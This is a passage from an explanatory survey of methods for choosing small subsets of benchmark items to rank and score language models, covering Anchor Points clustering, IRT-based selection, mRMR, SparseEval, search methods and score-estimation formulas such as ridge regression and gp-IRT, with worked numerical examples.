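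Vivek and colleagues deliberately left the training settings of the BERT-type models untuned to get a wide range of performance. On MRPC, accuracies ran from 32% to 90%, which makes many pairs of models easy to order. On QNLI, 13 of the 27 models had exactly the same accuracy, 50.5%, most likely because they had learned to give the same answer to every item. There is no true order among those 13 to recover, which may partly explain why every method did poorly on QNLI.

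The models and tasks are also old. The newest models in the pool date from 2023, and none of the open ones has more than 7 billion parameters. GLUE consists of short texts with two or three possible labels, and the models chose a label without working through the problem first. The results are good evidence about clustering on this kind of data, but much weaker evidence about benchmarks where a model writes a program or reasons for several pages before answering.

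### Why the weighted score beat the predictor

The predictor ranked models less well than the weighted score, which is a little surprising because it uses the source data more fully and is designed to estimate accuracy directly. Vivek and colleagues suspect that it assumes too much. It requires the target models to fall on the same lines as the source models, while the weighted score only requires items to correlate among the target models roughly as they do among the source models.

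In the example, every source model is 1 logit more confident on item 2 than on item 1. If the target models instead find the two items equally hard, the items still correlate perfectly, so item 1 represents item 2 as well as before and the weighted score is unaffected. But the predictor still adds 1 logit. For a target with a confidence of 0.40 on both items, it estimates 0.64 on item 2, and so credits the target with a right answer that it didn't give.

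Converting confidences into right and wrong answers adds another problem when there are few anchors, because a small change in confidence on one anchor can flip the predicted answers for its whole cluster. Suppose Y's confidence on item 1 drops from 0.60 to 0.49. Its weighted score falls only from 0.60 to 0.53, but its estimates for items 3 and 4 fall below 0.5 along with item 1, so its predicted accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

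The lines are also uncertain, since each requires estimating two numbers from only 10 source models. The small MMLU test is consistent with this explanation, since the predictor had only seven source models and did worse than random sampling.

The generative models without instruction training are a counterexample. In that group the predictor reached 0.535 and the weighted score 0.410. Average confidence seems to have been a poor guide to accuracy for these models. On SST-2, random items gave an area of 0.440 when scored by right answers and 0.278 when scored by confidence. The weighted score has the same weakness because it uses confidence, while the predictor avoids it by estimating the answers.

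Later comparisons disagree on whether the predictor or the weighted score is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 19 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores, using 50 items. When source and target models came from the same range, the predictor had an average score error of 3.6 points, against 4.9 for the weighted score and 4.8 for random sampling. Two differences from the original test could explain the reversal. They fitted the predictor's lines to at least 63 source models per benchmark, and they measured score error, which increases when an anchor is consistently easier than its cluster, even if the anchor ranks models perfectly. Bowyer and colleagues, however, left the predictor out of their main results because it did worse than the weighted average.

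### Two smaller demonstrations

Vivek and colleagues also ranked models on the six MMLU subjects they had mapped. The 14 models included LLaMA-7B, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In each of 100 runs, seven models served as sources for ranking the other seven.

| Subject | Random | Weighted score | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 0.532 | 0.711 | 0.640 |
| College chemistry | 0.390 | 0.477 | 0.267 |
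| College physics | 0.251 | 0.343 | 0.130 |
| Global facts | 0.251 | 0.151 | 0.052 |
| High-school European history | 0.596 | 0.667 | 0.620 |
| High-school physics | 0.245 | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| Average | 0.378 | 0.445 | 0.336 |

The weighted score did better on five of the six subjects, but the average gain in tau, 0.067, is small. Seven models make 21 pairs, so that gain corresponds to less than one extra pair in the right order. OpenLLaMA-7B also appears twice in the published list of models, so there may have been only 13 different ones. The test suggests that the method also works outside GLUE, but it is too small to show how much the method helps on knowledge questions.

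For SST-2, a set of three anchor sentences ranked models with a tau of 0.68. The first, "altogether, this is successful as a film", is plainly positive and represents about 410 of the 872 sentences. The second, which represents about 420, is a somewhat harder negative sentence about a film that had "taken promising material turned it into somber chamber drama". The third, "the jabs it employs are short, carefully placed and dead-center", is praise that many models misread, and it represents only about 44 sentences.

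The clustering did not use difficulty directly, but it selected an easy, a medium and a hard item. The weights follow the make-up of the benchmark, in which few sentences behave like the hard item, so that item has a weight of 0.05 and hardly affects the ranking. A method designed to separate strong models from each other might have given it far more weight.

### What later papers mean by "Anchor Points"

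Many later papers report that a new method beats "Anchor Points", but they often use that name for a procedure that differs from the original. Models' confidences are often unavailable, so researchers have adapted the method to right-or-wrong scores.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) describe their adaptation of the original method in *tinyBenchmarks*. They represent each item by the list of the source models' scores on it, group these lists with K-means, and keep the real item closest to the centre of each cluster. Each anchor's weight is its cluster's share of the items, as in the original. Their ideal anchor is an item that a model gets right if and only if it also gets a large set of other items right. They found that the method works well in some settings but can fail when the score patterns are accidental, for example with a model specialised in one domain.

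This changes which items count as similar. The squared distance between two items' lists of right-or-wrong scores is the number of source models that got exactly one of the two items right. An easy item and a hard one are therefore far apart, even if every model that solves the hard item also solves the easy one. Correlation between logits would put such a pair close together if the difference in difficulty were the same for every model.

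K-means has an advantage for estimating scores. Each cluster's centre is the average of its items, so the average of the centres, weighted by cluster size, gives every source model's full-benchmark score exactly. Error comes only from replacing each centre with a real item and from new models that don't follow the source models' pattern. Correlation clustering lacks this guarantee because its anchors can be systematically easier or harder than the items they represent. It also can't place an item that all the source models got right, as k-means can, because correlation is undefined when an item's scores are all identical.

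The versions in use differ in other ways. Bowyer and colleagues cluster score lists with K-means and take a weighted mean. Zhang and colleagues use K-medoids, but only on benchmarks scored by accuracy. *SparseEval*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, beats Anchor Points and other baselines on a matrix of right-or-wrong scores. A poor result for any of these versions is evidence against clustering on coarse data, but only indirect evidence against clustering on confidences.

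Yauney and colleagues followed the original method much more closely. They used the source models' confidences, correlations between items, K-medoids and the weighted score. They tested newer models, with up to 141 billion parameters, on harder benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and they had far more source models, usually 300. With only 10 items, anchor points ranked the target models more reliably than random sampling or any other selection method they tried. The original method's advantage on very small sets therefore extends beyond GLUE and the models of 2023.

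## Other ways to choose the items

Most later methods use right-or-wrong scores. Some, like the original method, select a small set of items that represents the whole benchmark. Others select the items that best separate strong models from weak ones, even if the set doesn't resemble the benchmark.

### Representative items in an IRT space

Clustering items by which source models answered them correctly becomes harder as the number of models grows. With hundreds of models, K-means clusters the items in hundreds of dimensions, where distances become less informative. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore also tried using IRT to represent each item with a few numbers before clustering.

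They use the two-parameter IRT model, in which the chance that a model answers an item correctly is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α·θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, α is how strongly the item depends on that ability (its discrimination), and a higher β means a harder item. If the benchmark tests several abilities, θ and α become lists of the same length, and α·θ is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

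Suppose each model has a single ability, and that a steep item has α = 2 and β = 1 while a shallow item has α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. A model of ability 0.5 has a 50% chance of answering either item correctly. Moving from ability 0 to ability 1 raises the chance of success from 27% to 73% on the steep item, but only from 44% to 56% on the shallow one. An answer to the steep item therefore gives more information about whether a model's ability is above or below 0.5.

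The selection goes as follows.

1. Fit the IRT model to the source models' right-or-wrong scores, which gives an α and a β for every item.
2. Describe each item by these estimates, which come to at most 16 numbers.
3. Run K-means on the descriptions, then pick and weight the anchors in the same way as with raw scores.

Two items with the same α but different difficulties (β) can fall into different clusters, as they can with raw scores, because each item's description includes its difficulty.

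With 100 items per benchmark, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated scores to within about 2 points on average. For a model that gets half the benchmark right, an estimate from 100 random items would be off by about 4 points. Not all of the improvement comes from the choice of items, because their best method also uses the IRT model to predict how the target would do on the items it wasn't given.

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, raise two objections. One is that 395 language models are too few to fit IRT models with up to 15 abilities. With 15 abilities, each item has 16 parameters, or about one for every 25 right-or-wrong answers to it, and the models' abilities have to be estimated from the same data. Bowyer and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 10 abilities with 15 to 50 source models and found some support for this objection, since one ability usually worked best on right-or-wrong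 scores.

Clustering can also cover the range of abilities badly. K-means puts more centres where items are dense, so a benchmark full of easy items gets many easy anchors and perhaps very few that are hard enough to separate the strongest models.

### Informative items

Kipnis and colleagues choose items by Fisher information, which measures how much one answer narrows down the estimate of a model's ability. In the two-parameter model with a single ability, an item's information at ability θ is:

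I(θ) = α² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that a model of that ability gets the item right. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so an item is most informative about models that have an even chance on it. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which picks items separately for each model, plots this for HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark. High discrimination helps a great deal when an item's difficulty is close to the model's ability, and makes little difference when it is far away.

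Three invented items show the pattern.

| Item | α | β | Information at ability 0 | Information at ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| H | 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Item F is by far the most informative item for models near ability 0 and the least informative for models near ability 3, which almost always get it right. No item is the most informative at every ability, so a method needs a rule for combining information across abilities.

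*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes two such rules. The simpler one adds up each item's information over all the source models and takes the items with the highest totals. Suppose two source models have ability 0 and one has ability 3, and the benchmark also contains an exact twin of F. The totals are 2.01 each for F and its twin, 0.55 for G and 0.34 for H, so a two-item set would contain F and its twin, which provide almost no information about the strongest model.

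The other rule adds one item at a time, accounting for the items already in the set. It picks the item that most reduces the sum of the standard errors of the models' estimated abilities, where a standard error is 1 over the square root of the total information. If F is already in the set, the sum is 12.1. Adding the twin lowers it to 8.5 and adding H lowers it to 3.9, so the rule picks H.

*metabench* handles the problem by dividing the abilities into bands. Kipnis and colleagues started with the results of more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks, which had 28,632 items in total. For each benchmark, they took these steps.

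1. Remove items that more than 95% of models solve, items on which scores hardly vary, and items whose scores barely correlate with the total.
2. Draw 10,000 random subsets and keep the one that best predicts the full scores of models held out for the purpose. This leaves 350 items.
3. Fit the two-parameter model, with one ability, to those 350 items.
4. Divide the range of fitted abilities into bands and keep the most informative item in each band.

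The final set has 858 items, an average of 143 per benchmark. Estimates from it had a root mean squared error (which counts large misses more heavily than a plain average does) of 1.24 points per benchmark, and 0.58 points for the average of all six benchmarks. For each benchmark, the error was lower than that of the best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size.

That comparison doesn't isolate the choice of items, because Kipnis and colleagues also scored the two sides differently. They scored the random subsets by the share of right answers, and their own set partly by the abilities that the IRT model inferred. Ability estimates had already helped at the 350-item stage, before they selected any items by information. On HellaSwag, the error was 0.85 points with ability estimates, against 1.68 for the best random subset of 350. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gain was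 tiny (1.42 against 1.45).

The random subsets also did well, with a median error below 3 points on all six benchmarks using 200 items or fewer. Kipnis and colleagues conclude that random selection is enough for anyone who only wants a medium-sized version of a benchmark. Their own method needs a large pool of source models to fit the item parameters well. Bowyer and colleagues found that it tended to do poorly with the 15 to 50 source models they used.

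*MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures discrimination using the option each language model picked as well as whether it was right. It assumes that every answer option has a certain plausibility, and that a language model either "knows" the item or doesn't, with a probability that depends on its abilities. Knowing the item adds a bonus d to the plausibility of the correct option, and this bonus is the item's discrimination.

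On a question with four equally plausible options, a model that hasn't learned the item picks the right answer 25% of the time. A model that has learned it is right 75% of the time if d is 2.2, and 98% of the time if d is 5. If d is 0, both models are right 25% of the time, so the item can't be used to distinguish them.

Wang and colleagues describe each item by its discrimination, the plausibility of its options and the abilities it needs, then run K-means and keep one item per cluster. The chosen items are therefore meant to represent the whole set on all three features, rather than being simply the items with the largest d. Their basic score is a plain average of the answers, so a cluster of five items counts as much as a cluster of 500.

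The model was fitted on 80% of a pool of 213 language models and tested on the rest. Across five benchmarks, the estimated scores were off by an average of 2.7 points when they were plain averages over the chosen items, and by 2.3 points when predictions for the unseen items were added. The error was smallest on MMLU-Pro, where using 2.5% of the items (about 300) gave an average error of 1.2 points. A random sample of that size would typically be off by a little over 2 points.

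### Relevant items that don't repeat each other

Choosing items by Fisher information depends on the IRT model being roughly right. Bowyer and colleagues don't fit an IRT model. They instead use minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), a general method for choosing a few useful measurements out of many. Researchers were using it on gene data by 2005.

The method uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An item's relevance is the mutual information between the source models' scores on it and their full-benchmark scores. Its redundancy is the average mutual information between the models' scores on it and their scores on each item already chosen. Checking every possible set is infeasible, so the algorithm works greedily, picking the best available item at each step and never revisiting that choice.

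1. Choose the item with the highest relevance.
2. For every remaining item, divide its relevance by its redundancy with the items chosen so far.
3. Add the item with the highest quotient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set is large enough.

Here is one step with eight source models, listed from strongest to weakest on the full benchmark. To keep the arithmetic short, relevance here means the information an item gives about whether a model is in the top or bottom half. Values are in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

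| Item | Scores | Relevance | Redundancy with A | Relevance minus redundancy | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0.55 | – | – | – |
| B | 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0.55 | 0.95 | −0.41 | 0.57 |
| C | 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.58 |
| D | 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 3.87 |

Items A, B and C tie on relevance, so suppose we select A first. B then adds nothing, because its scores are identical to A's. C is as relevant as B and separates the third model from the fourth, which A can't do. But dividing relevance by redundancy selects D, which is much less relevant, because D has almost nothing in common with A. Subtracting redundancy instead would select C.

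D also shows a risk of using a small pool of source models. Its redundancy is low partly because the weakest model got it right, which could be a lucky guess. With eight source models, the rule can't distinguish an item that tests something new from one with a bit of noise in it.

Bowyer and colleagues tried both versions on real benchmarks, and the quotient led to better predictions. Ignoring redundancy tended to do worse than either. They estimate an item's relevance from the models' full-benchmark scores, by checking how close the scores are among models that gave the same answer. They don't split the models into halves, as in the table, because this wastes information when there are few models.

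mRMR is fast because it only has to compare each remaining item with the items already chosen. On right-or-wrong scores, it ran orders of magnitude faster than every comparable method except random sampling. When the target models resembled the source models, mRMR combined with a regression on the chosen items gave the best rankings in the comparison.

### Swapping items to reduce the remaining error

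*SparseEval* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, ICLR 2026) starts with a complete anchor set and improves it. Right answers again count as 1 and wrong ones as −1.

1. Choose a starting set, either at random or by K-means, whichever works better on a small group of held-out models.
2. Train a small neural network to predict the source models' full-benchmark scores from their answers to the anchors.
3. Compute the network's error for each source model, which is its prediction minus the true score.
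4. Remove the anchor with the smallest gradient. The gradient measures how much the overall error would change if the scores on that anchor changed slightly.
5. Add the outside item whose scores line up best with the errors. To measure this, multiply each model's score on the item by the error for that model, add the products and ignore the sign.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 (ten times in the experiments), then train a final network on the finished set.

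Suppose the network's errors for four source models are +0.04, +0.03, −0.02 and −0.05. An item that only the first two models solved scores 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.14. The network overrates exactly the models that solved this item, so including it would let the network correct its errors. An item that only the first and last models solved scores 0.02, and an item that all four solved scores 0.

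The gradient rule is easiest to understand with a weighted sum in place of the network. The size of an anchor's gradient is then proportional to the size of its weight, so the rule removes the anchor that contributes least to the prediction.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues held out 100 of their roughly 5,000 models for the final test. The table gives Kendall's tau for sets of 20 items. "Combined IRT" is the best method from *tinyBenchmarks*. It clusters items in IRT space and mixes the weighted average with IRT predictions. The second-to-last column shows results for the *SparseEval* network on randomly drawn items.

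| Benchmark | Anchor Points | Combined IRT | Random items, same network | SparseEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.769 | 0.641 | 0.741 | 0.863 |
| GSM8K | 0.844 | 0.802 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| HellaSwag | 0.796 | 0.661 | 0.728 | 0.857 |
| MMLU | 0.727 | 0.569 | 0.774 | 0.832 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.803 | 0.712 | 0.800 | 0.878 |
| WinoGrande | 0.694 | 0.533 | 0.726 | 0.794 |
| Average | 0.772 | 0.653 | 0.771 | 0.849 |

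On MMLU, ignoring ties, *SparseEval* ordered about 92% of model pairs correctly, compared with 86% for Anchor Points and 78% for the combined IRT method. It also beat both on every other benchmark.

In the column for random items, a trained network ranked models as well on average as Anchor Points did with its clusters and fixed weights. So a good part of the advantage over Anchor Points comes from training on thousands of models, whichever items are used.

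Choosing the items still helps at this size. On ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, the average tau was 0.781 for random items, 0.854 for K-means anchors and 0.868 after the swaps, all with the same kind of network. Most of the gain from selection came from clustering. MMLU and WinoGrande can't be used for this comparison because their published K-means results are identical to the random ones at every size. With 100 items, the choice hardly mattered on MMLU, where random items reached 0.903 and *SparseEval* 0.908.

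The combined IRT method's weak results are also partly due to the small number of items. With 100 items, its average error on MMLU was 2.2 points, close to the 2 points that Maia Polo and colleagues reported, and its tau was 0.829. Anchor Points gave erratic results in the same experiment. On ARC, its tau fell from 0.868 with 80 items to 0.578 with 100, and its score error rose from 2.3 points to 10.6. One bad set of items could explain this, so any single figure for the method is hard to trust.

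Zhang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the network needs enough source models to train reliably. On HellaSwag, tau stayed above 0.90 with a fifth of the training data, but that fifth was still nearly 1,000 models. A team with 20 source models can't assume that the swaps would help.

### Searching for a good set directly

All these methods use some indirect sign that an item will be useful. Li and Xiong (2025), in *Towards Optimal Evaluation Efficiency for Large Language Models*, argue for searching directly for the subset whose plain average best reproduces the source models' known scores. They take the difference between each source model's accuracy on the subset and on the full benchmark, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. They then look for the subset that makes this result, Q, as small as possible.

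The simplest search draws many random subsets and keeps the one with the lowest Q. Simulated annealing instead changes a single subset step by step.

1. Start with a random subset and a high "temperature" T.
2. Swap one item for another from outside the subset and recompute Q.
3. If Q falls, accept the swap. If Q rises by ΔQ, accept it anyway with probability exp(−ΔQ/T).
4. Multiply T by a number slightly below 1 and go back to step 2.
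5. At the end, return the best subset seen along the way.

Accepting some bad swaps early lets the search leave a subset that no single swap can improve. At a temperature T of 0.02, a swap that raises Q by 0.01 has a 61% chance of being accepted. Once T falls to 0.002, the chance is below 1%.

Li and Xiong tested both searches on MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K against random sampling and two kinds of clustering. The searches and random sampling had the smallest errors, although random sampling varied a lot from one draw to the next. Clustering did worse, and its results depended on how Li and Xiong compressed the lists of model scores beforehand.

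These subsets were large, though. Five per cent of MMLU is about 700 items, and Li and Xiong went up to 40%. Anchor points were already known to lose their advantage at such sizes, so the result has little bearing on sets of 10 to 30 items. The annealing also ran for only 100 steps at most, so it could replace no more than 100 of those 700 items.

A search can also overfit the source models. Among 10,000 random subsets, a few will match the scores of 30 source models almost perfectly by luck, but they may not match the scores of new models. Bowyer and colleagues guard against this in their own random search by fitting a regression on three quarters of the source models and picking the subset that best predicts the scores of the remaining quarter. But with 30 source models, that leaves only seven or eight for comparing 10,000 subsets.

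Even so, mRMR did not consistently beat this brute-force search in the tests on document summaries, where items have graded scores instead of right-or-wrong ones.

### What representative and discriminating sets cost

Vivek and colleagues argued that a set of highly discriminating items no longer resembles the benchmark. Bowyer and colleagues saw this when they plotted the difficulty of the selected items. The sets chosen by clustering, on raw scores or in IRT space, roughly matched the benchmark's distribution of difficulty, including items that nearly every model solves or fails. The mRMR sets concentrated on items of medium difficulty.

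This is partly built into the measure. An item's relevance can't exceed the uncertainty in its scores, which is 1 bit if half of the models solve it and 0.29 bits if 95% do. So an easy item can't provide much information about most models, however well it tracks overall ability.

If an item doesn't separate the models, that is a good reason to leave it out of a set used for ranking. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and every target model solves the same 400 and fails the same 200, so only the other 400 separate the models. A 20-item set with the same mix has eight useful items, while a set chosen to separate the models could have 20. Clustering reduces the waste because items that all the source models solved can share one anchor with a large weight, but that anchor still takes up a place in the set.

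However, the discriminating set distorts the scores. A model that solves half of the separating items has a true score of 60%, and one that solves all of them has 80%. On the discriminating set, they would average about 50% and 100%. The order is right, but these averages can't be used as estimates of the benchmark score until someone fits a function to convert them.

It is also less useful for ranking models stronger than the source models. If a new model solves all 20 items, the set can't distinguish it from an even better one, whereas a representative set still has some items that no source model could solve. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their mRMR sets for models much stronger or weaker than the source models.

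Which items are of medium difficulty can change even when the models stay the same. Coding benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A problem that a model solves in half its attempts is of medium difficulty at k = 1, but at k = 4 the chance of success is 94%. A problem solved in 10% of attempts is hard at k = 1, but the chance rises to 81% at k = 16. Bowyer and colleagues chose sets of items using single-attempt results and then predicted pass@k for k up to 64. The mRMR and Anchor Points sets both did well when they contained 5% of the items, but Anchor Points was clearly better at 10% and 15%.

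Discriminating items are also harder to identify when there are few source models. With the smallest pools of source models, Bowyer and colleagues got the lowest score errors from the broad sets of items produced by clustering in IRT space, although those sets still ranked models less well. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of models that process audio, used only 18 models, 12 for choosing items and six for testing. Anchor Points did best with 30 items or fewer. With 200 random items, estimated scores had a 0.96 correlation with true scores. Over all sizes, random sampling beat selection by variance and was level with an IRT-based method (0.891 against 0.892). Six test models are too few to settle small differences, but elaborate selection clearly brought little benefit.

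None of these methods work without source results. *Scales++* (2025) instead chooses items by the cognitive demands they make, which don't depend on any model's past answers. It reduced the upfront work of selection by a factor of more than 18, and its prediction errors remained competitive.

The clearest practical advantage of mRMR is stability. Bowyer and colleagues repeated each selection with different random seeds, source models and set sizes, and measured how often the same items were selected again. The mRMR sets were more consistent than those of all the other competitive methods. This stability makes the ranking depend less on which source models a team had, but it doesn't make the set accurate. For example, a method that always picked the ten easiest items would be perfectly stable but nearly useless for ranking models.

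Sets chosen greedily are also easier to extend than sets chosen by clustering, because the first 10 items mRMR picks are also the first 10 of its 20-item set.

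## Turning answers on the anchors into a ranking

Once the target models have answered the anchors, a formula turns each model's answers into a score for ranking. Researchers can choose this formula largely independently of the items. A regression, for example, works on both random items and clustered anchors. Two formulas can rank the same models differently from the same answers.

### Plain and weighted means

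The plain mean is the share of anchors that a model gets right. It needs no source models, but with 10 anchors it can take only 11 values, so a ranking of 77 models will contain many ties.

The weighted mean multiplies each answer by its anchor's cluster weight, which depends only on the cluster's size. The calculation does not compare the result with the source models' known scores, so if the anchors are easier than the items they represent, every model's score will be too high.

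### Ridge regression

A regression makes that check. It looks for the weights that best reproduce the source models' full-benchmark scores from their answers to the anchors, and then applies the same weights to the targets:

score(m) = w₀ + Σₖ wₖ × xₖ

Here xₖ is 1 if model m gets anchor k right and 0 if not, wₖ is the weight of that anchor, and w₀ is a base score.

Ordinary least squares would choose the weights that minimise the squared errors on the source models. But with 30 source models and 50 anchors, many different sets of weights would fit the source scores exactly, and most would predict badly for new models. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, which leaves a single best answer:

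minimise Σ (true score − predicted score)² + λ Σₖ wₖ²

The first sum runs over the source models, and a larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. To choose λ, Bowyer and colleagues predict each source model's score from the others and keep the λ with the smallest error.

Four source models and two anchors are enough to show the effect.

| Source model | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | True score | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 0.25 |
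|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 65 | 65 | 63 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 45 | 45 | 47 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Least squares gives anchor 1 a weight of 35 points and anchor 2 a weight of 15, with a base of 30. Ridge reduces the weights to 28 and 12 and raises the base to 35. With both methods, a target that solves only anchor 1 ranks above one that solves only anchor 2, whereas a plain mean would tie them.

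The penalty also pulls predictions towards the average, so the best model's predicted score is too low and the worst model's is too high. In the example, this doesn't change the order of the models. Bowyer and colleagues saw the same pull towards the average on real benchmarks.

### Adding pairs of items

Ridge regression adds up separate contributions from each anchor. Sometimes the combination matters. Suppose models that solve neither of two anchors average 30 on the benchmark, those that solve only the first average 60, those that solve only the second average 50, and those that solve both average 90. Separate contributions of 30 and 20 would put the last group at 80. The missing 10 points need a third term, which counts only when a model gets both anchors right:

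score = 30 + 30x₁ + 20x₂ + 10x₁x₂

With 100 anchors there are 4,950 such pairs, far too many to estimate one by one from 30 source models. Kernel ridge regression avoids this by comparing the target with each source model directly. The similarity of two models i and j is:

K(i, j) = (number of anchors that both get right + 1)²

Squaring the bracket produces a term for every pair of anchors. The predicted score is a weighted sum of the target's similarities to the source models, so 30 source models need only 30 coefficients, however many anchors there are. The coefficients are (K + λI)⁻¹y, where y is the list of the source models' true scores and I is the identity matrix.

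Using a cube instead of the square would add triples of anchors. Bowyer and colleagues tried powers from 1 to 4 on right-or-wrong scores, and the square usually gave the best predictions. They suspect the higher powers overfit.

### Regressions fitted separately to each target

Regression can also run across items instead of across models. *Learning More from Less* (2026) describes each item by one number, the share of source models that solve it. For each target, it fits a ridge regression from this number to the target's answers on the anchors, predicts the answers to the remaining items, and combines the predictions with the real answers. The method estimates very few quantities, so it is suitable when source models are scarce. In that situation, it ranked models more reliably than a version that used every source model's answer to each item.

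Zhang and colleagues use a method of this type called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It starts from the plain mean on a random sample and uses predicted answers only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

score = mean on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (mean prediction on untested items − mean prediction on the sample)

Suppose a model gets 70% right on a sample that makes up 5% of the benchmark. A regression predicts 66% on the sampled items and 63% on the others, so the sample was probably a little easier than the rest. AIPW lowers the score by 0.95 × 3 points, to about 67%.

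### Ability estimates from IRT

We can also rank the targets with an IRT model. We have already estimated each item's discrimination α and difficulty parameter β from the source models' answers. For each new target, we find the ability θ that makes its answers to the anchors most probable, then rank the targets by θ.

With one ability, this turns out to be another weighted count. The most probable θ is the one at which:

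Σₖ αₖ × xₖ = Σₖ αₖ × pₖ(θ)

where pₖ(θ) is the chance that a model of ability θ solves anchor k. If every α is positive, the right-hand side rises with θ, so ranking models by θ is the same as ranking them by the sum of the discriminations of the anchors they solve.

Suppose three anchors have discriminations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and a model of ability 0.5 has an even chance of solving each. A target that solves only the first has an estimated ability of 0.97, and one that solves only the other two has an estimated ability of 0.03, so the model with fewer right answers ranks higher. Difficulty does not affect the order, so solving a hard anchor counts for no more than solving an easy one with the same discrimination.

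But an ability isn't a benchmark score, and a model with several abilities has no single θ to sort by. Maia Polo and colleagues solve both problems with an estimator called performance-IRT (p-IRT). It uses the target model's real answers on the anchors and the predicted probability of a correct answer on every other item. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of them anchors. If a target solves 35 anchors and has an average predicted chance of 62% on the other 950 items, its estimated score is (35 + 0.62 × 950)/1,000, or 62.4%.

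Nearly all of that score comes from the IRT model. This keeps random noise low, especially when a target's answers on several benchmarks help estimate its abilities. But if the IRT model fits the items poorly, more anchors won't necessarily remove the error.

### Mixing IRT with the weighted mean

The weighted mean has roughly the opposite weakness. Maia Polo and colleagues treat it as roughly unbiased but noisy when there are few anchors, and treat p-IRT as steady but possibly biased. Their generalised p-IRT, or gp-IRT, combines the two:

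score = λ × weighted mean + (1 − λ) × p-IRT score

This λ is unrelated to the ridge penalty. If the weighted mean is unbiased with variance v, and p-IRT has bias b and no variance, the expected squared error is λ²v + (1 − λ)²b², which is smallest when λ = b²/(b² + v).

To estimate b, they fit an IRT model to some of the source models and measure how far its predictions are from the other source models' scores. For v, they divide the average variance σ² of single answers by 4n, where n is the number of anchors. Dividing by n would be right for a random sample, but they include the factor of 4 because they assume that well-chosen anchors halve the standard error.

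If σ² is 0.2 and b is 3 points, the weighted mean gets a weight of 0.26 with 20 anchors, 0.47 with 50 and 0.90 with 500. If the target in the last example has a weighted mean of 70%, its gp-IRT score is about 66%.

The factor of 4 is a guess, and may overstate the anchors' accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues tested clustering on right-or-wrong answers, the weighted mean was no more accurate than a random sample of the same size. Even so, Maia Polo and colleagues found that gp-IRT was always at least as accurate as the mean alone, whether they chose the items at random or by clustering. With 100 items from MMLU, its estimate was off by more than 4 points for only one of 99 target models.

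IRT-based estimation may be less suited to tracking a training run. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) compared scores at successive checkpoints of ten training runs. With IRT-based estimates, the curves were noisier and scores rose less steadily. That noise could matter more to a developer choosing between two neighbouring checkpoints than a small average error over many different models.

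### Why a smaller score error may not improve the ranking

All these formulas make errors, but only some errors change the order of the models. We can write a model's estimated score as its true score plus an error c that all models share and an error e that belongs to that model:

estimate(m) = true(m) + c + e(m)

When we compare two models, c cancels:

estimate(A) − estimate(B) = true(A) − true(B) + e(A) − e(B)

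Two models swap places only if the difference between their own errors is larger than their true gap and in the opposite direction.

Random sampling ranks models more reliably when they all answer the same items. Suppose A solves 70% of a benchmark and B solves 65%, with 10% of the items solved only by A and 5% only by B. With 100 random items, each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points. If each model answered its own sample, the gap between them would have a standard error of 6.6 points, and A would come out ahead about 78% of the time. On a shared sample, items that both solve or both fail don't affect the gap, so its standard error falls to 3.8 points and A comes out ahead about 90% of the time.

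This helps explain two results for weighted anchors that seem to conflict. On GLUE, sets of 1 to 30 anchors ranked models better than random items did. But in tests by Zhang and colleagues, 50 anchors estimated scores no more accurately than random sampling. An anchor that is easier than the rest of its cluster raises many models' estimated scores at once, which adds to the score error but affects the ranking much less.

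The conditions also differed. Vivek and colleagues used models' confidences and very small sets, while Zhang and colleagues used right-or-wrong answers and larger sets, and didn't measure rankings. Bowyer and colleagues measured both score error and rankings on larger sets. Weighted anchors had a 35% higher average score error than random sampling, but ordered only slightly fewer pairs of models correctly (87.2% against 88.5%). Much of the extra error was therefore probably shared between models. Shared error can't be the whole explanation, though, because weighted anchors still ranked models slightly worse. Their advantage on GLUE also depended on the small size of the sets.

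### Random items with a better formula

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods that predict benchmark scores from a few items, using 19 benchmarks with 277 to 50,000 items each. Seven benchmarks came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 448 models, and six came from another public leaderboard, HELM-Lite, with 83. Five were GLUE tasks with the 87 model-prompt combinations from the original anchor-point study. The last was ImageNet, a test of image recognition, with 110 image models.

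In each of 100 runs, a random 75% of the models served as sources and the rest as targets. Each target answered 50 items, or 100 or 200 in further runs. The table shows the average score error in percentage points.

| Choice of items | Formula | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 random sets | Ridge | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Random | Ridge | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
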